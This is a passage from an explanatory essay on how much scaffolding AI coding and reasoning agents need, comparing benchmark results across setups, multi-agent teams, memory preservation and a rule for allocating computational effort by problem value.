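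Coding agents show a similar trend. In 2024, SWE-agent gave GPT-4 Turbo specially designed commands for viewing and editing files. The model solved 18% of the problems in an easier version of SWE-bench, compared with 11% with only an ordinary command line. A year later the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and no tool except the command line. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified with it, while Anthropic reported 72.7% for the model in its own setup. The relative advantage of the richer setup had shrunk from about 64% to 12%, though the tests and setups differ too much for an exact comparison. Anthropic's setup was itself simple, with a command line and an editing tool but without the planning tool that Anthropic had used with the previous model.

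Adding agents can even make results worse. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, keeping the computing budget equal. A team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where members could work on separate parts. On tasks that required one long sequence of steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also stopped improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

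In other comparisons, the choice of scaffold has a large effect with strong models. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code. In December 2025, the Princeton researchers who run the benchmark reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting errors in the automatic grading raised the second figure to 95%. Both scaffolds had a loop and tools, so the result shows that a poorly matched scaffold can keep a good model from performing well, but not whether more structure is better. In early 2026, however, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that Claude Code and Codex did not significantly outperform its own simpler scaffolds on its software tasks with the same models.

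In one recent case, GPT-6 Astra did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning. This gave the model a better memory of its own work without adding a planner or critic. Together with the disappearance of to-do lists and planning tools, this result suggests that models now learn during training to do much of the planning that scaffolds used to supply, but still need software to provide memory because their weights do not change during use.

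Control over effort may be another such job. In *Where Cognition Lives*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) built a small system to find out which functions training produces and which need explicit machinery. Its networks, which had 4 to 6 million weights, worked out the result of a series of rearrangements. Most problems were worth one point and some were worth eight, and the networks had a limited amount of computation to divide among them. Training taught the networks to solve the problems but not to spend more computation on the valuable ones, even when the part that decided when to stop received a nearly perfect signal of each problem's value.

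An explicit rule did this easily. It chose the number of steps $n$ by

$$n^* = \arg\max_n\left[\hat{s}\,\hat{p}(n) - \lambda n\right]$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the problem's estimated value, $\hat{p}(n)$ is the estimated chance of solving it in $n$ steps and $\lambda$ is the price of a step. The rule earned 0.698 of the available points, compared with 0.546 for one that considered only difficulty and 0.467 for equal effort on everything. The experiment was favourable to the rule, because a problem's value had nothing to do with its content, so learning to solve problems gave the networks no reason to represent it. A large model that reads a user's request can often tell from the wording how much is at stake.

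Claude Code currently leaves part of this decision to people. Developers who build on it can set how much the model reasons and cap the number of turns or the cost. Anthropic warns that without a cap, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can keep the loop running for a long time.
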